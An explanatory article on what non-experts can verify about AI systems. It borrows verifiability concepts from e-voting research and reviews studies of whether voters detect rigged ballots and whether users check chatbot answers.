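# What non-experts can verify about AI systems and their outputs

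## What does it mean for an outsider to verify a claim?

To verify a claim is to establish from evidence that it is true, without relying on the word of whoever makes it. Companies, public bodies and news media make many claims about artificial intelligence (AI): that a chatbot's answer is correct, that a model passed its safety tests, that a photograph came from a camera rather than an image generator, that nobody reads a user's conversations. Most people who hear such claims are outsiders. They did not build the system and have no access to the computers that run it, and few could understand its code if they saw it. Developers often publish too little for outsiders to check their claims. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims from the public disclosures of 12 developers and judged only 21% directly verifiable from the material released with them.

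The most exact definitions of what an outsider can check come from research on electronic voting. An election has to convince the losers, who have reason to doubt the result. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) therefore assume that officials, manufacturers, machines and voters may all be untrustworthy, and ask what evidence would still convince a sceptic.

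### Why computerised voting needed outside checks

An observer at a paper election can watch the ballot box all day and then watch the count, but nobody can watch a computer handle votes in the same way. Kremer, Ryan and Smyth (2010), in *Election verifiability in electronic voting protocols*, point out that a computer may alter voting records in ways that voters and observers can't detect, and that malware on a voting terminal could change a vote as the voter enters it. Ali and Murray (2016), in *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, mention documented cases of machines that switched votes between candidates, or added and subtracted votes at random, during live elections. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the country's voting computers in 2009.

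Inspecting the software beforehand is not enough to verify an election result, because an inspector can miss a fault and a voter cannot tell whether the machine in the booth runs the program that was inspected. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) notes that confidence in a result that depends on software can be no better than confidence that the software is correct, untampered and properly installed. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, calls a voting system software independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. One way to achieve this is to use paper ballots that people can recount by hand. Another is to have the system publish enough data for outsiders to check the result themselves. *Towards end-to-end verifiable online voting* (2019) notes that these outsiders verify the data the election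 produced rather than the machinery.

These data are kept in a public record, which voting researchers call a bulletin board. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) describes it as a log that anyone can read, that only grows, and that nobody can secretly alter. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2015), a pamphlet for readers without technical training, begins with the simplest case, in which officials post every voter's name next to that person's vote. Each voter can check her own line, and anyone can add up the votes. Voters then don't have to trust officials to count correctly, but their votes are not private.

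Working systems therefore post encrypted votes, with mathematical proofs that the officials counted them properly. Some kinds of encryption allow a count without decrypting any individual ballot. Keeler and Smyth give an example with small numbers, in which a vote for candidate 2 is encrypted as the pair (10, 12) and a vote for candidate 1 as (20, 11). Anyone can multiply the pairs term by term, keeping only the remainders after division by 23, to get (16, 17). The holder of the secret key decrypts that pair to 3, the sum of the two votes, without decrypting either vote.

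### Three tests

Kremer and colleagues turned the idea of checking an election into three tests, each a formula that is true or false once someone fills in the data.

*Individual verifiability* means that a voter can test whether an entry on the public record is consistent with her vote and the private values she recorded while voting, such as the random number used to scramble her ballot. Nobody else can do this for her without learning her vote and those values.

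*Universal verifiability* means that any observer can check whether the announced outcome follows from the recorded ballots. The check uses the proofs that officials published during the count and requires no secret information.

*Eligibility verifiability* also needs only public data. The observer checks the ballots against the published credentials of registered voters to test whether every ballot came from a registered voter and no voter cast more than one. Kremer and colleagues made this a separate property because earlier researchers had sometimes treated it as part of universal verifiability and more often neglected it.

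A test is worth running only if a pass means something, so the definition adds two requirements. The first is *soundness*: whatever dishonest officials or machines do, data that pass the tests are right. No single ballot may pass the individual test of two different voters. Otherwise officials could point two people who voted alike to the same line and use the spare line as they pleased. For a given set of ballots, the universal test may accept only one outcome. For a given set of credentials, the eligibility test may accept only one set of ballots. The central condition joins the individual and universal tests. For an election with *n* voters it reads:

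IV(1) and IV(2) and … and IV(*n*) and UV ⇒ announced votes = votes cast, in some order

Here IV(1) means that voter 1's individual test passes, and UV that the universal test passes.

The other requirement is *effectiveness*, which means that all the tests pass in at least one way of running the election. Without it, a test that always fails would count as sound, since it would never approve a wrong result. *SoK*, a review of the formal definitions by Cortier, Galindo and colleagues (2016), makes the same point about a judge who rejects every election.

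### An election with five voters

Suppose a club with five members votes on a proposal and posts the simplest kind of public record, a list of names next to votes. Ana, Ben and Carla vote yes, and David and Eve vote no, so the proposal should pass three to two. The club's computer then makes three errors. It changes Ben's vote before posting it, adds a ballot from Frank, who is not a member, and counts Carla's correctly posted yes as a no.

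| Name | Vote cast | Entry on the public record | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | **no** | no |
| Carla | yes | yes | **no** |
| David | no | no | no |
| Eve | no | no | no |
| Frank | none | **no** | no |

The club announces one yes and five no. Anyone who adds up the record gets two yes and four no, so the universal test fails. Carla could not have found the miscount by checking her own entry, because that entry is correct and the error came later. Anyone who compares the record with the membership list finds that Frank is not a member, so the eligibility test fails too. Once the club corrects both errors, the record shows two yes and three no. Both public tests now pass, but the result is still wrong. Only Ben can correct it, because only he knows that he voted yes.

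Ben may have trouble proving it. The officials can answer that he voted no and has changed his mind, and a member who did vote no could falsely make the same complaint. Benaloh and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, dispute resolution, for which some systems issue signed receipts that are hard to forge. Ben also has to check his vote in the first place, and many voters do not. Cortier and colleagues therefore work with a tolerance. They limit the probability that a wrong result passes every check, and let the designer choose how many honest votes may be miscounted before a result counts as wrong. Even a tolerance of one vote would approve the club's result after the two public corrections, although that result reverses the decision.

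Eligibility can be harder to check than it was in Frank's case. If Eve had stayed at home and the computer had entered a vote in her name, comparing the votes with the membership list would not have revealed it. The formal test guards against this by requiring each ballot to be tied to a credential that the voter holds. Helios 2.0, a web-based system that the Catholic University of Louvain used to elect its president in 2009, had no such protection. Kremer and colleagues proved that it offered individual and universal verifiability, but found that it lacked eligibility verifiability, so dishonest administrators could stuff the ballot box. Cortier and colleagues trace the weakness to the server that keeps the record. Only that server checks who may vote, so it can add ballots for people who never did. Louvain had 25,000 eligible voters, so there would have been many absentees in whose names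 ballots could be added.

Another voting system, Civitas, met all three definitions, but only if its registrars issue credentials honestly. Ordinary election procedures can also provide a partial check. Crimmins, Rhea and Halderman (2021) observe in *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* that many jurisdictions publish a list of everyone who cast a ballot, which lets observers compare the number of names with the number of votes.

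All of this checking takes place on computers, so the checker still has to trust a machine. Kremer and colleagues require the tests to run in an environment the checker trusts, because malicious software could report a pass every time. But the checker can choose that environment. An election happens once, on the officials' equipment, while anyone can repeat the tests on other machines with software from a rival party. When checking programs disagree, Benaloh and colleagues count an alleged error only if it comes with evidence specific enough for people to confirm by hand.

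### From ballots to AI

Kremer, Ryan and Smyth wrote about elections, so applying their three tests to AI means adapting them, and their proofs do not carry over with the vocabulary. There are precedents for such an adaptation. *Design and Analysis of Secure Exam Protocols* (2015) used the voting definitions as a model for exams, and OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* moved from the example of a voter checking that the count included her signed vote to a similar proof for machine learning.

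The closest forerunner is *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article on automated decisions such as visa lotteries and tax audits. The article observes that publishing a rule does not reassure the person a decision affects, who can still wonder whether officials used that rule in her case. It proposes designing systems that can prove that the authority announced its rules and applied them consistently in every case.

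*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) describes how a protocol of Kroll's does this. For each decision, the authority posts three sealed values to a public log, one for the person's data, one for its own secret input and one for the result. It also posts a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result follows from the inputs without revealing them. A person who thinks the authority misused her data can file a claim, and a newspaper, an oversight body or any member of the public can judge it. Later analysis found that the original design shared Ben's difficulty, since anyone subject to a decision could falsely accuse the authority.

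For AI the three kinds of verifiability become three plainer questions.

- **Did the system handle my case correctly?** A bank announces that a certain model scores its loan applications. An applicant whom it turns down wants to know whether that model produced her score, from the figures she sent.
- **Is the general claim true?** A developer writes in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards, that the model refused 98% of requests for help with building weapons. To recompute the figure, an outsider would need the requests, the answers and the scoring rule.
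- **Did only entitled things count?** A company says that it trained an image generator only on pictures it had licensed. The pictures take the place of ballots and the licences that of the electoral register, and an outsider would have to match one list against the other.

### Where the likeness fails

The loan applicant is worse off than Ben, because AI systems usually have no public record. The provider (the company or body that runs the system for others) keeps the logs. Each user sees only her own conversations, and nobody outside can compare them with other users'. Some proposals would change this. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) sets out which cryptographic methods could make each stage of an AI system's development and use checkable. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf)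 keep a log in which each entry is cryptographically bound to the ones before it, so that a third party could recheck any decision.

Experience with voting suggests that such a log would itself need protection. *Fixing the Achilles Heel of E-Voting* presents attacks on Helios, Civitas and Belenios that become possible when the bulletin board is not ideal. Rausch, Huber and Kuesters (2025), in *Verifiable E-Voting with a Trustless Bulletin Board*, note that a real board may drop votes or give different people different versions of the record.

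A second difference is in what counts as correct. An election has a rule, fixed in advance, that turns any set of votes into exactly one result, and soundness has no meaning without such a rule. Some questions to an AI system, such as a multiplication, also have exactly one correct answer. But a request for a summary, or for advice on whether to change jobs, has many acceptable answers, and no formula picks out one. Even if the bank proved that its announced model scored the applicant, this would not show that the model predicts well who repays loans. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit, since it shows that an authority followed its rules but not whether the rules are good.

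Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, whereas two people who add up the club's record must get the same total. A user who repeats a question and gets a different answer has learned almost nothing about whether somebody tampered with the first one. Kroll wrote in a post for the London School of Economics that computerised lotteries have the same problem. Even with the full source code, a reviewer cannot confirm that the right person won, because the draw depended on the state of the machine at that moment. A provider could store the random values along with the prompt, which would let anyone who has the model repeat the run, but most users do not have the model.

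Another difference is that observers check the count after the election is over, while a statement such as "this model is safe" covers conversations that nobody has had yet. Kroll and colleagues note that no amount of testing can make an observer certain what a program would do in an untested situation. Publishing every test result would let outsiders confirm the results, but they would still have to judge whether the model is safe.

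### Own checks, delegated checks and expert testimony

According to Benaloh and colleagues, a voter can check the election herself, rely on others she picks, such as a party or a newspaper, or accept the official outcome. Claims about AI fall into similar categories.

A person without special training can carry out an *own check* with ordinary tools. Ben does this when he reads his line on the record, and so does a reader who opens a source that a chatbot has cited and looks for the quotation. A *delegated check* takes skill but no private access, so a person can choose who does it for her. Examples are recomputing an encrypted tally and rerunning a published test on a model that anyone can download. *Expert testimony* is a statement that others can only believe or doubt, because they lack the skills or access of the people making it. At Louvain, the administrators' assurance that they had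 added no ballots was testimony. So is the report of an auditor who examined a company's unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement.

A delegated check differs from testimony because a doubter can ask someone else to repeat it, even if it is too difficult for the doubter to do. Most people cannot recompute an encrypted tally, but anyone who distrusts one recount can ask a second expert, even one who hopes to find fraud. Benaloh and colleagues call a voting system end-to-end verifiable only if verification is not restricted to a privileged few and voters can choose the software for it. When only one auditor has seen an AI model, people who distrust that auditor have no one else to ask.

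A claim that anyone is free to check may not have been checked properly. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It remained for two years in code that anyone could read, despite expert review and commercial tools built to find that kind of error. Bernhard and colleagues distinguish a verifiable election from a verified one. A verifiable election is verified only if enough people carry out the checks and report failures, and the authorities act on the reports.

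A claim can move from one group to another when the evidence changes. If the developer in the earlier example published its requests, the model's answers and the scoring rule, the 98% figure would move from testimony to a delegated check. Outsiders would still have to take the developer's word that those answers came from the model customers now use.

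## When people are given a way to check, do they use it?

Researchers hold mock elections with secretly rigged equipment to find out whether voters carry out the checks that only they can make. They measure the *detection rate*, which is the share of people who notice the fault, and the *reporting rate*, which is the share who tell someone able to act on it. Researchers usually let participants believe the study is about how easy a voting system is to use, because people who knew about the fault would look for it.

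### A mock election in Michigan

Many American polling places use ballot marking devices. The voter chooses candidates on a touchscreen, the machine prints those choices on a paper ballot, and the voter takes the ballot to a scanner that counts it. Malicious software could print a different name from the one the voter touched. A recount would not reveal this, because the paper itself would be wrong and only the voter knows what it should show.

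For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor in 2019. They modified voting machines to print ballots with 13 contests from the city's 2018 election. On every printout, one contest differed from what the voter had chosen. An observer noted whether each of the 241 participants examined the paper for at least two seconds.

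Of the 91 people who received no prompt, 40% looked at the printout. Only 7.8% identified the error in a survey afterwards, and six people (6.6%) told a poll worker. The other participants each received one of six prompts.

| Prompt | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| Spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
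| At the scanner: the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| At the scanner: have you reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates to vote for, plus "official record" | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| List of candidates to vote for, plus "have you reviewed?" | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign had no measurable effect, and 11 of the 30 people who walked past it did not notice it. The reminder at check-in did no better. When voters were reminded at the scanner, with the ballot in their hands, reporting rose to 14% on average. Reporting became common only when people also had a list to compare the ballot with. The groups were small, and only the increase to 86% in the last row was statistically significant.

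Participants' comments suggest why so few looked. Some thought they had finished voting when they left the touchscreen. One told a poll worker, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." Thirteen people volunteered in the survey that they had not reviewed the paper or should have.

### Not looking and not seeing

A voter can miss a misprint by not examining the ballot, or by examining it and overlooking the change. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) argue in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* that earlier studies did not separate these failures, because they counted people who never examined the ballot as having overlooked the change. They ran a mock election at Rice University with 108 people, who voted from a list of candidates and kept the list throughout. Only 25 examined the printout, but 19 of those 25 (76%) found at least one change.

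When on-screen instructions reminded people to check the ballot, both before voting and after printing, 44% examined it, compared with 2% of those who saw no reminders. People also examined shorter ballots more often, with 33% checking a ballot with 5 contests and 14% checking one with 40.

In a second experiment, reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) required 64 people to compare the printout with their list and circle any errors. Across 1,440 contests, the participants missed three changes and raised one false alarm, an accuracy of 99.7% per contest (the paper gives 99.8%). Most of those contests contained no errors, however. If the experimental groups were equal in size, the ballots contained 224 changes, and participants caught almost 99% of them.

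Such accuracy takes time. People spent an average of 57 seconds on a ballot with 5 contests and almost 4 minutes on one with 40. In Michigan, half of those who missed the error had fed their ballot into the scanner within 32 seconds of printing it.

The Rice experiments show that people can find changes if they have a list and use it, but not that looking is enough. In Michigan, 40% of unprompted voters looked, but about a fifth as many could name the error afterwards. When voters were reminded that the paper was the official record, 92% looked but only 16% reported anything. The Michigan threshold for looking was two seconds, so a glance would have counted, and voters without a list had to check 13 contests from memory. When Bernhard and colleagues handed out lists, 73% of the people who followed theirs exactly noticed the error, compared with one of the eight who departed from theirs.

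The two failures therefore need different remedies. Officials can help voters who don't look at the paper by reminding them at the right moment and giving them a table and enough time. Voters who look but miss the change need something that makes comparison easier, such as a shorter ballot or a list of choices they wrote at home. Persuading everyone to glance at the paper would do little for voters who have nothing to compare it with. Similarly, a person checking a source that a chatbot has cited has to open it and then notice if it doesn't support the answer.

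### How many complaints an attack would cause

Bernhard and colleagues also worked out how good checking would have to be to expose a stolen election. Suppose that *N* people vote and that the winner leads by a fraction *m* of the votes. Moving one vote from the winner to the loser closes the gap by two, so the attacker needs *mN*/2 altered ballots in the final count. Suppose also that voters notice, report and correct a fraction *d* of the misprints. Only 1 − *d* of them survive, so the attacker has to misprint more ballots than the count requires:

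misprints = (*mN*/2) / (1 − *d*)

Voters complain about a fraction *d* of these:

complaints = (*mN*/2) × *d*/(1 − *d*)

With 1,000 voters and a margin of 1%, the attacker needs five altered ballots to survive.

| Share of misprints that voters correct | Ballots misprinted | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (Michigan, no prompt) | 5.4 | 0.35 |
| 14% (Michigan, reminders at the scanner) | 5.8 | 0.8 |
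| 20% | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 |
| 86% (Michigan, list and question) | 36 | 31 |

At the rate the researchers measured without prompts, officials would receive about one complaint for every three polling places of this size. Doubling a low rate barely helps, but at high rates complaints rise steeply, because each correction adds a complaint and forces the attacker to misprint another ballot.

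Officials also receive complaints when nothing is wrong, from voters who misremember or touched the wrong name. A voter who complains usually can't prove that the machine was at fault, so officials need a threshold for acting. If they would rerun an election only after 1% of voters had complained, then with a margin of 0.5%, voters would have to correct more than 80% of misprints to reach that threshold. An investigation costs less, so officials might begin one when 0.1% complain, which would require voters to correct 29% of misprints. If the threshold were lower still, somebody who wants to discredit an honest election could more easily reach it by recruiting voters to make false complaints.

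### From noticing to reporting

The *d* in the formula covers only people who report what they see. Many studies of online voting did not separate noticing from reporting. Hilt, Mack and colleagues measured each in an online experiment with 437 people in Germany (*Why Johnny Checks but Doesn't Alert*, 2026). Participants voted on a computer and could then scan a code with a second device, such as a phone, to see the ballot the server had stored. They voted twice, first in an honest referendum and then in a rigged party election.

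The researchers rigged the second vote in one of two ways. Some participants who checked saw a ballot for a different party. Others never received a code to scan and instead saw a green tick and a message that their vote had already passed the check.

Participants used one of three systems. The baseline copied the system used in a 2024 election held by the German association for computer science. The improved system had plainer wording, reasons to check, a report button and a separate website for reports. It also came with a step-by-step guide, with instructions such as to report at once if no code appears. The third system was the improved one without the guide.

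| System | Altered vote: noticed | Altered vote: reported | Check suppressed: noticed | Check suppressed: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.6% | 8.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |
| Improved, no guide | 76.7% | 58.9% | 41.6% | 20.8% |
| Improved, with guide | 74.7% | 67.7% | 70.0% | 58.6% |

With the baseline system, most people saw that their vote was wrong, but only 8.2% reported it. This gap is partly due to the design. The baseline's checking page had no report button, and participants could learn how to report a problem only from an FAQ page, which about a third of them opened. The 8.2% is therefore evidence of what happens when an election offers a check but hides the way to report a failure, as the real election's materials did. It is a poor measure of how willing people are to complain.

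The improvements raised reporting of altered votes from 8% to 68%. The increase in noticing them, from 62% to 75%, was not statistically significant. The guide made a clear difference only when the attacker had suppressed the check.

Hilt and colleagues asked people who had noticed a fault why they had not reported it. Of the 45 people who kept silent with the baseline system, 22 attributed the fault to something harmless, most often their own mistake, and 12 did not know that they could report it or how. With the full improved system, nobody said they didn't know about reporting or how to do it, but 10 of the 21 who kept silent still attributed the fault to something harmless. A report button does not help a voter who thinks that she pressed the wrong name. Some participants in Michigan also blamed themselves for errors that the researchers had programmed.

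The same pattern appears outside voting. Hilt and colleagues cite research in which people visited a phishing site, a fake page built to steal passwords, 27 times on average before anyone reported it.

### When the attacker removes the check

A voter can notice the wrong party on the screen by comparing it with her choice, but to notice that a check is missing, she has to remember that it should have appeared. In Switzerland's online voting system, each voter receives a sheet by post with a different code for every party. After she votes, the website displays a code that should match the one beside her choice. Malicious software on her computer has no access to the codes on her sheet, so it cannot change her vote and still show the right code. But it can leave out the code and show a message congratulating her on voting.

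In *Towards Improving the Efficacy of Code-Based Verification in Internet Voting*, Kulyk, Volkamer and colleagues tested whether people notice a wrong or missing code in a laboratory study with 128 participants. With materials modelled on the Swiss ones, 16 of 21 people noticed a wrong code, but only 2 of 20 noticed a missing one. Other participants received a sheet that the researchers had redesigned as a series of numbered steps, with instructions for what to do if a code was wrong or missing. With this sheet, all 23 people shown a wrong code noticed it, and 9 of 21 noticed a missing one.

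People who noticed a wrong code did not always react in a way that would expose the attack. Some would have logged in and voted again. If the attacker did not interfere with the second attempt, the voter would be satisfied and officials would never hear about the wrong code. Others would have called the support number on the website, which in a real attack might belong to the attacker.

Software that altered a vote can also intercept the voter's complaint and display a false confirmation, so she needs a way to check that the complaint arrived. Hilt, Mack and colleagues added two codes to the posted sheet for this purpose in *Implementing and Evaluating the Usability of Reliable Voter Complaints*. The voter enters the first code on a separate complaints website. The second, which only the real election servers can produce, should then appear on her screen. If it does not, her complaint has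 not arrived, and she should try again on another device.

In one experiment, 150 people received their materials by post and voted on a system that suppressed the check. Between 36% and 54% noticed, depending on the version of the system, and 64 of the 67 people who noticed tried to complain. The baseline group in the other experiment stayed silent, but the posted materials in this one included directions for complaining.

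Of the 48 people who had complaint codes and tried to use them, 30 first complained through the attacker's fake page. Seventeen of those 30 then complained again from another device, probably because the second code had not appeared. In total, 35 of the 48 (73%) got a complaint through, compared with 6 of 16 without codes. Even with codes, fewer than four in ten of all the people whose check the attacker had suppressed delivered a complaint, because many had not noticed anything missing.

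### Misunderstanding what a check shows

Some voters believe they have checked their vote when they have not. Marky, Kulyk and colleagues (2018), in *What Did I Really Vote For?*, studied a method called the Benaloh challenge. The voter's computer encrypts her choice, and she then either casts the encrypted vote or tests it. To test it, she has the computer reveal how it encrypted the vote, so that independent software can check whether the vote contains her choice. Because she decides only after the computer has encrypted her choice, a computer that alters votes risks exposure each time it does so. A tested vote is no longer secret, so she must discard it and make a new one.

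The 95 participants were old enough, or nearly old enough, to vote in their first national election, and all had instructions to verify their votes. In the version already used in real elections, voters had to copy data between web pages and compare 43-character codes. Of the 31 people who tried it, 61% completed the check. Another eight (26%) said they had verified their vote, but screen recordings showed that they had stopped partway. Two versions with less copying raised completion to 81%.

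Many participants were also puzzled that they could not cast the vote they had tested. They thought the check was about their ballot, but it gives evidence about the computer. A voter who tests three encryptions and then casts a fourth has reason to think the computer encrypts votes correctly, but she has not checked the one she cast.

Protecting ballot secrecy also creates confusion. In a 2026 online experiment by Hilt and colleagues, the checking page let voters edit the picture of their ballot so that a screenshot couldn't prove to a vote buyer how they had voted. Nine participants who noticed the altered vote or the missing check did not report it because they thought editing the picture had corrected the problem.

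*E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) tested a stronger protection, which gives voters fake voting credentials along with a real one. A voter under pressure can hand over a fake credential, or vote with it while the person pressuring them watches, and the system silently leaves that vote out of the count. Of 120 people who tried this in a Boston park, 96% understood what the fakes were for, but 10% voted with one by mistake. The system didn't warn them because a warning on the screen would have revealed to anyone watching that the credential was fake.

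Users' satisfaction with a check is weak evidence that it works. In Kulyk and colleagues' study, participants rated the original Swiss-style system about 80 out of 100 for usability when nothing was wrong with it, but hardly anyone noticed when its code disappeared. In Hilt and colleagues' online experiment, people who missed the fault rated the rigged system as more trustworthy than did people who noticed it.

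### Checking in real elections

Election authorities can count how many voters check their votes in a real election, though researchers cannot rig one to see who notices. Estonia lets online voters confirm with a phone app that their vote has reached the server. Nearly 10% did so in the 2024 European Parliament election, the highest rate up to then, according to *I-voting* (2025), a page from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA). Hilt and colleagues cite a rate of 25% for an election of the German computer science association, whose members presumably know more about computers than most voters.

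The detection rate can't be higher than these figures, because a voter who never opens the app can't see a fault in it. If one voter in ten checks, and all of them notice and report a wrong vote, *d* is 10%. In the example with 1,000 voters and a margin of 1%, that gives about half a complaint on average.

Mock elections may overestimate or underestimate how often real voters check. Kortum and colleagues expect real voters to check more than their participants did, because something is at stake. But Hilt and colleagues note that they paid people to complete the online study, which may have led some to check who would not in a real election. Even at the record rate, nine out of ten Estonian online voters did not check, so real stakes do not appear to be enough to make most people do so.

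### Can a few alert checkers protect everyone?

Defenders of verifiable systems reply that most voters don't have to check. Kortum and colleagues cite the computer scientist Dan Wallach's argument that if one voter in a precinct catches an altered ballot, that is enough for officials to isolate and examine a machine. The arithmetic supports this for large attacks. If each altered ballot has a 6.6% chance of prompting a complaint, the chance that *k* altered ballots prompt none is 0.934 to the power of *k*. That is 71% for five ballots and about 0.1% for 100. In a state with five million voters and a margin of 0.5%, the complaint formula gives almost 900 complaints even at the unprompted Michigan rate.

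So somebody would almost certainly complain, but officials would still have to recognise the pattern. Those 900 people are fewer than one voter in 5,000. Scattered across a state, they might look like the usual number of people who pressed the wrong name, unless officials log every complaint centrally and know how many to expect. Bernhard and colleagues recommend keeping such records, and including complaints from voters who think they made the mistake themselves.

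The reply is weakest in small contests, where an attacker may need to change only a few ballots. It also assumes that the attacker cannot tell who will check. But a ballot marking device might be able to target voters who are less likely to catch a change, such as those who leave contests blank (in Michigan, they seemed somewhat less likely to notice errors) or those who use large text or audio because they see poorly. The Benaloh challenge avoids much of this problem because the computer has to commit to an encrypted ballot before the voter decides whether to test it.

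Tampering is also easier to detect when fewer people use the machines, because an attacker has to alter a larger share of their ballots to change the result. In Maryland, most voters mark paper ballots by hand and only 1.8% use a ballot marking device. To overturn a margin of 0.5%, an attacker would have to alter about one in seven of the ballots these machines print. A correction rate of 6.7% would then be enough for 1% of the machines' users to complain.

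Even where a few checkers can protect an election's result, they do not protect each voter. Exposing a rigged machine does not restore the votes it altered earlier in the day. This matters more for AI systems that give each person a different output, because a user who catches a chatbot's error has not checked anyone else's answer.

Officials could also appoint checkers instead of waiting for volunteers. Kortum and colleagues recommend live audits, in which trained teams vote on randomly chosen machines during election day and follow a script. If the printout differs from the script, the mismatch can't be put down to a voter misremembering their choices. The machine must not be able to recognise the auditors, for example because they vote unusually fast, so Wallach and Kortum have proposed scripts that imitate the choices and pace of real voters. Bernhard and colleagues are less hopeful,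 citing earlier work that found such testing cannot reliably rule out an attack large enough to change the result. They consider it safest for most people to mark their ballots by hand until studies show that voters catch misprints in real elections.

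## Can a user tell whether an AI's answer is right?

People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare the reply with. They need another way to test it, and how hard that is depends on the kind of answer.

### What it takes to check an answer

Users can test some answers directly. A cook learns whether a recipe works by making it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can run it on last year's figures, whose total they already know, although a formula that passes may still fail on other data. A reader who gets a quotation with a link can open the page and search for the words. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) uses a school physics example in which a force of 4 newtons pushes a 2 kg block across a frictionless surface. The wrong version of the chatbot's answer gives an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared.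 Anyone who looks up the rule that force equals mass times acceleration can multiply 2 by 8 and get 16 newtons instead of 4.

Other answers take about as much work to check as to produce. To find out whether a summary of a 200-page report left out something important, a user has to read the report, which the summary was meant to spare them. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment with this kind of answer. Participants answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant, which they could check by watching the relevant part. In the last round, the researchers replaced the assistant with one that gave wrong answers, without telling participants. Participants gave 45% of their answers about short videos and 60% of their answers about long ones without watching the relevant part, and only around 20% of those answers were right.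 They were about as confident as people who had no assistant.

Users cannot judge some answers at all. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged an AI's answers to problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for each one they judged correctly. Those who saw only the answer were right 53.8% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. People in this group judged 80% of the answers correctly when they said they already knew the solution, but only 47% when they said they could not solve the problem. The same answer can therefore be easy for one user to check and impossible for another, who needs an expert or a machine that helps with expert work.

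### Why fluent writing is no evidence

A sign of quality is useful only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, composes text from words that are likely to follow one another, and its writing is just as fluent when the facts are wrong. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (*GHOSTCITE*, 2026) asked 13 models for references to computer science papers. Each model fabricated between 14% and 95% of its references. The fabricated references combined real researchers' names and real conferences with plausible titles, so a reader could not identify them by appearance.

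Warren and colleagues measured how well people can tell right chatbot answers from wrong ones. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one answer for at least 30 seconds. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. One wrong answer gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high, and ended with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional as the right answer.

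Long explanations can also mislead people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which answers were right.

A confident answer can also make users lose track of what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately used questions the AI usually got wrong. Participants who saw its advice almost stopped answering "I don't know". When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without the AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Paying for accuracy reduced the effect, but much of it remained.

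### What users say they do

In May 2025 Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. They found that 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, reading the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had written about the topic. Respondents seldom asked the chatbot how confident it was or compared several chatbots.

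*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries, using mostly open questions. Of the users, 38% said they always checked, 51% checked selectively and 11% did not check. These answers may not be fully reliable, because some people who claimed to check everything also said they relied on a chatbot's summaries uncritically.

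The written replies show more clearly how people choose what to check. About a quarter said it depended on how serious a mistake would be for them. Others checked when something looked odd. "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me," one wrote, and another followed a "gut instinct". This saves effort but misses wrong answers that look plausible. Most of the users (82%) had heard of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces in convincing language. Lack of warning therefore doesn't explain the habit, but the effort of checking may explain more. One of eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would click on a source but probably not read further if she was in a rush.

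Surveys differ on how often people follow the links in AI answers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that, across six countries, a third of people said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British survey said they clicked through. That survey was part of a study by a publishers' association, whose members lose visitors when people don't click.

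In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 27 markets, about 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to news sources. That figure is low mainly because it includes everyone who doesn't use chatbots for news. On the institute's *Our podcast* (2026), the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas warned that people may not remember what they did, or may describe what they think they should do.

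### What the logs record

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used software records, which do not depend on people's memory, to analyse the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above the search results. Participants clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

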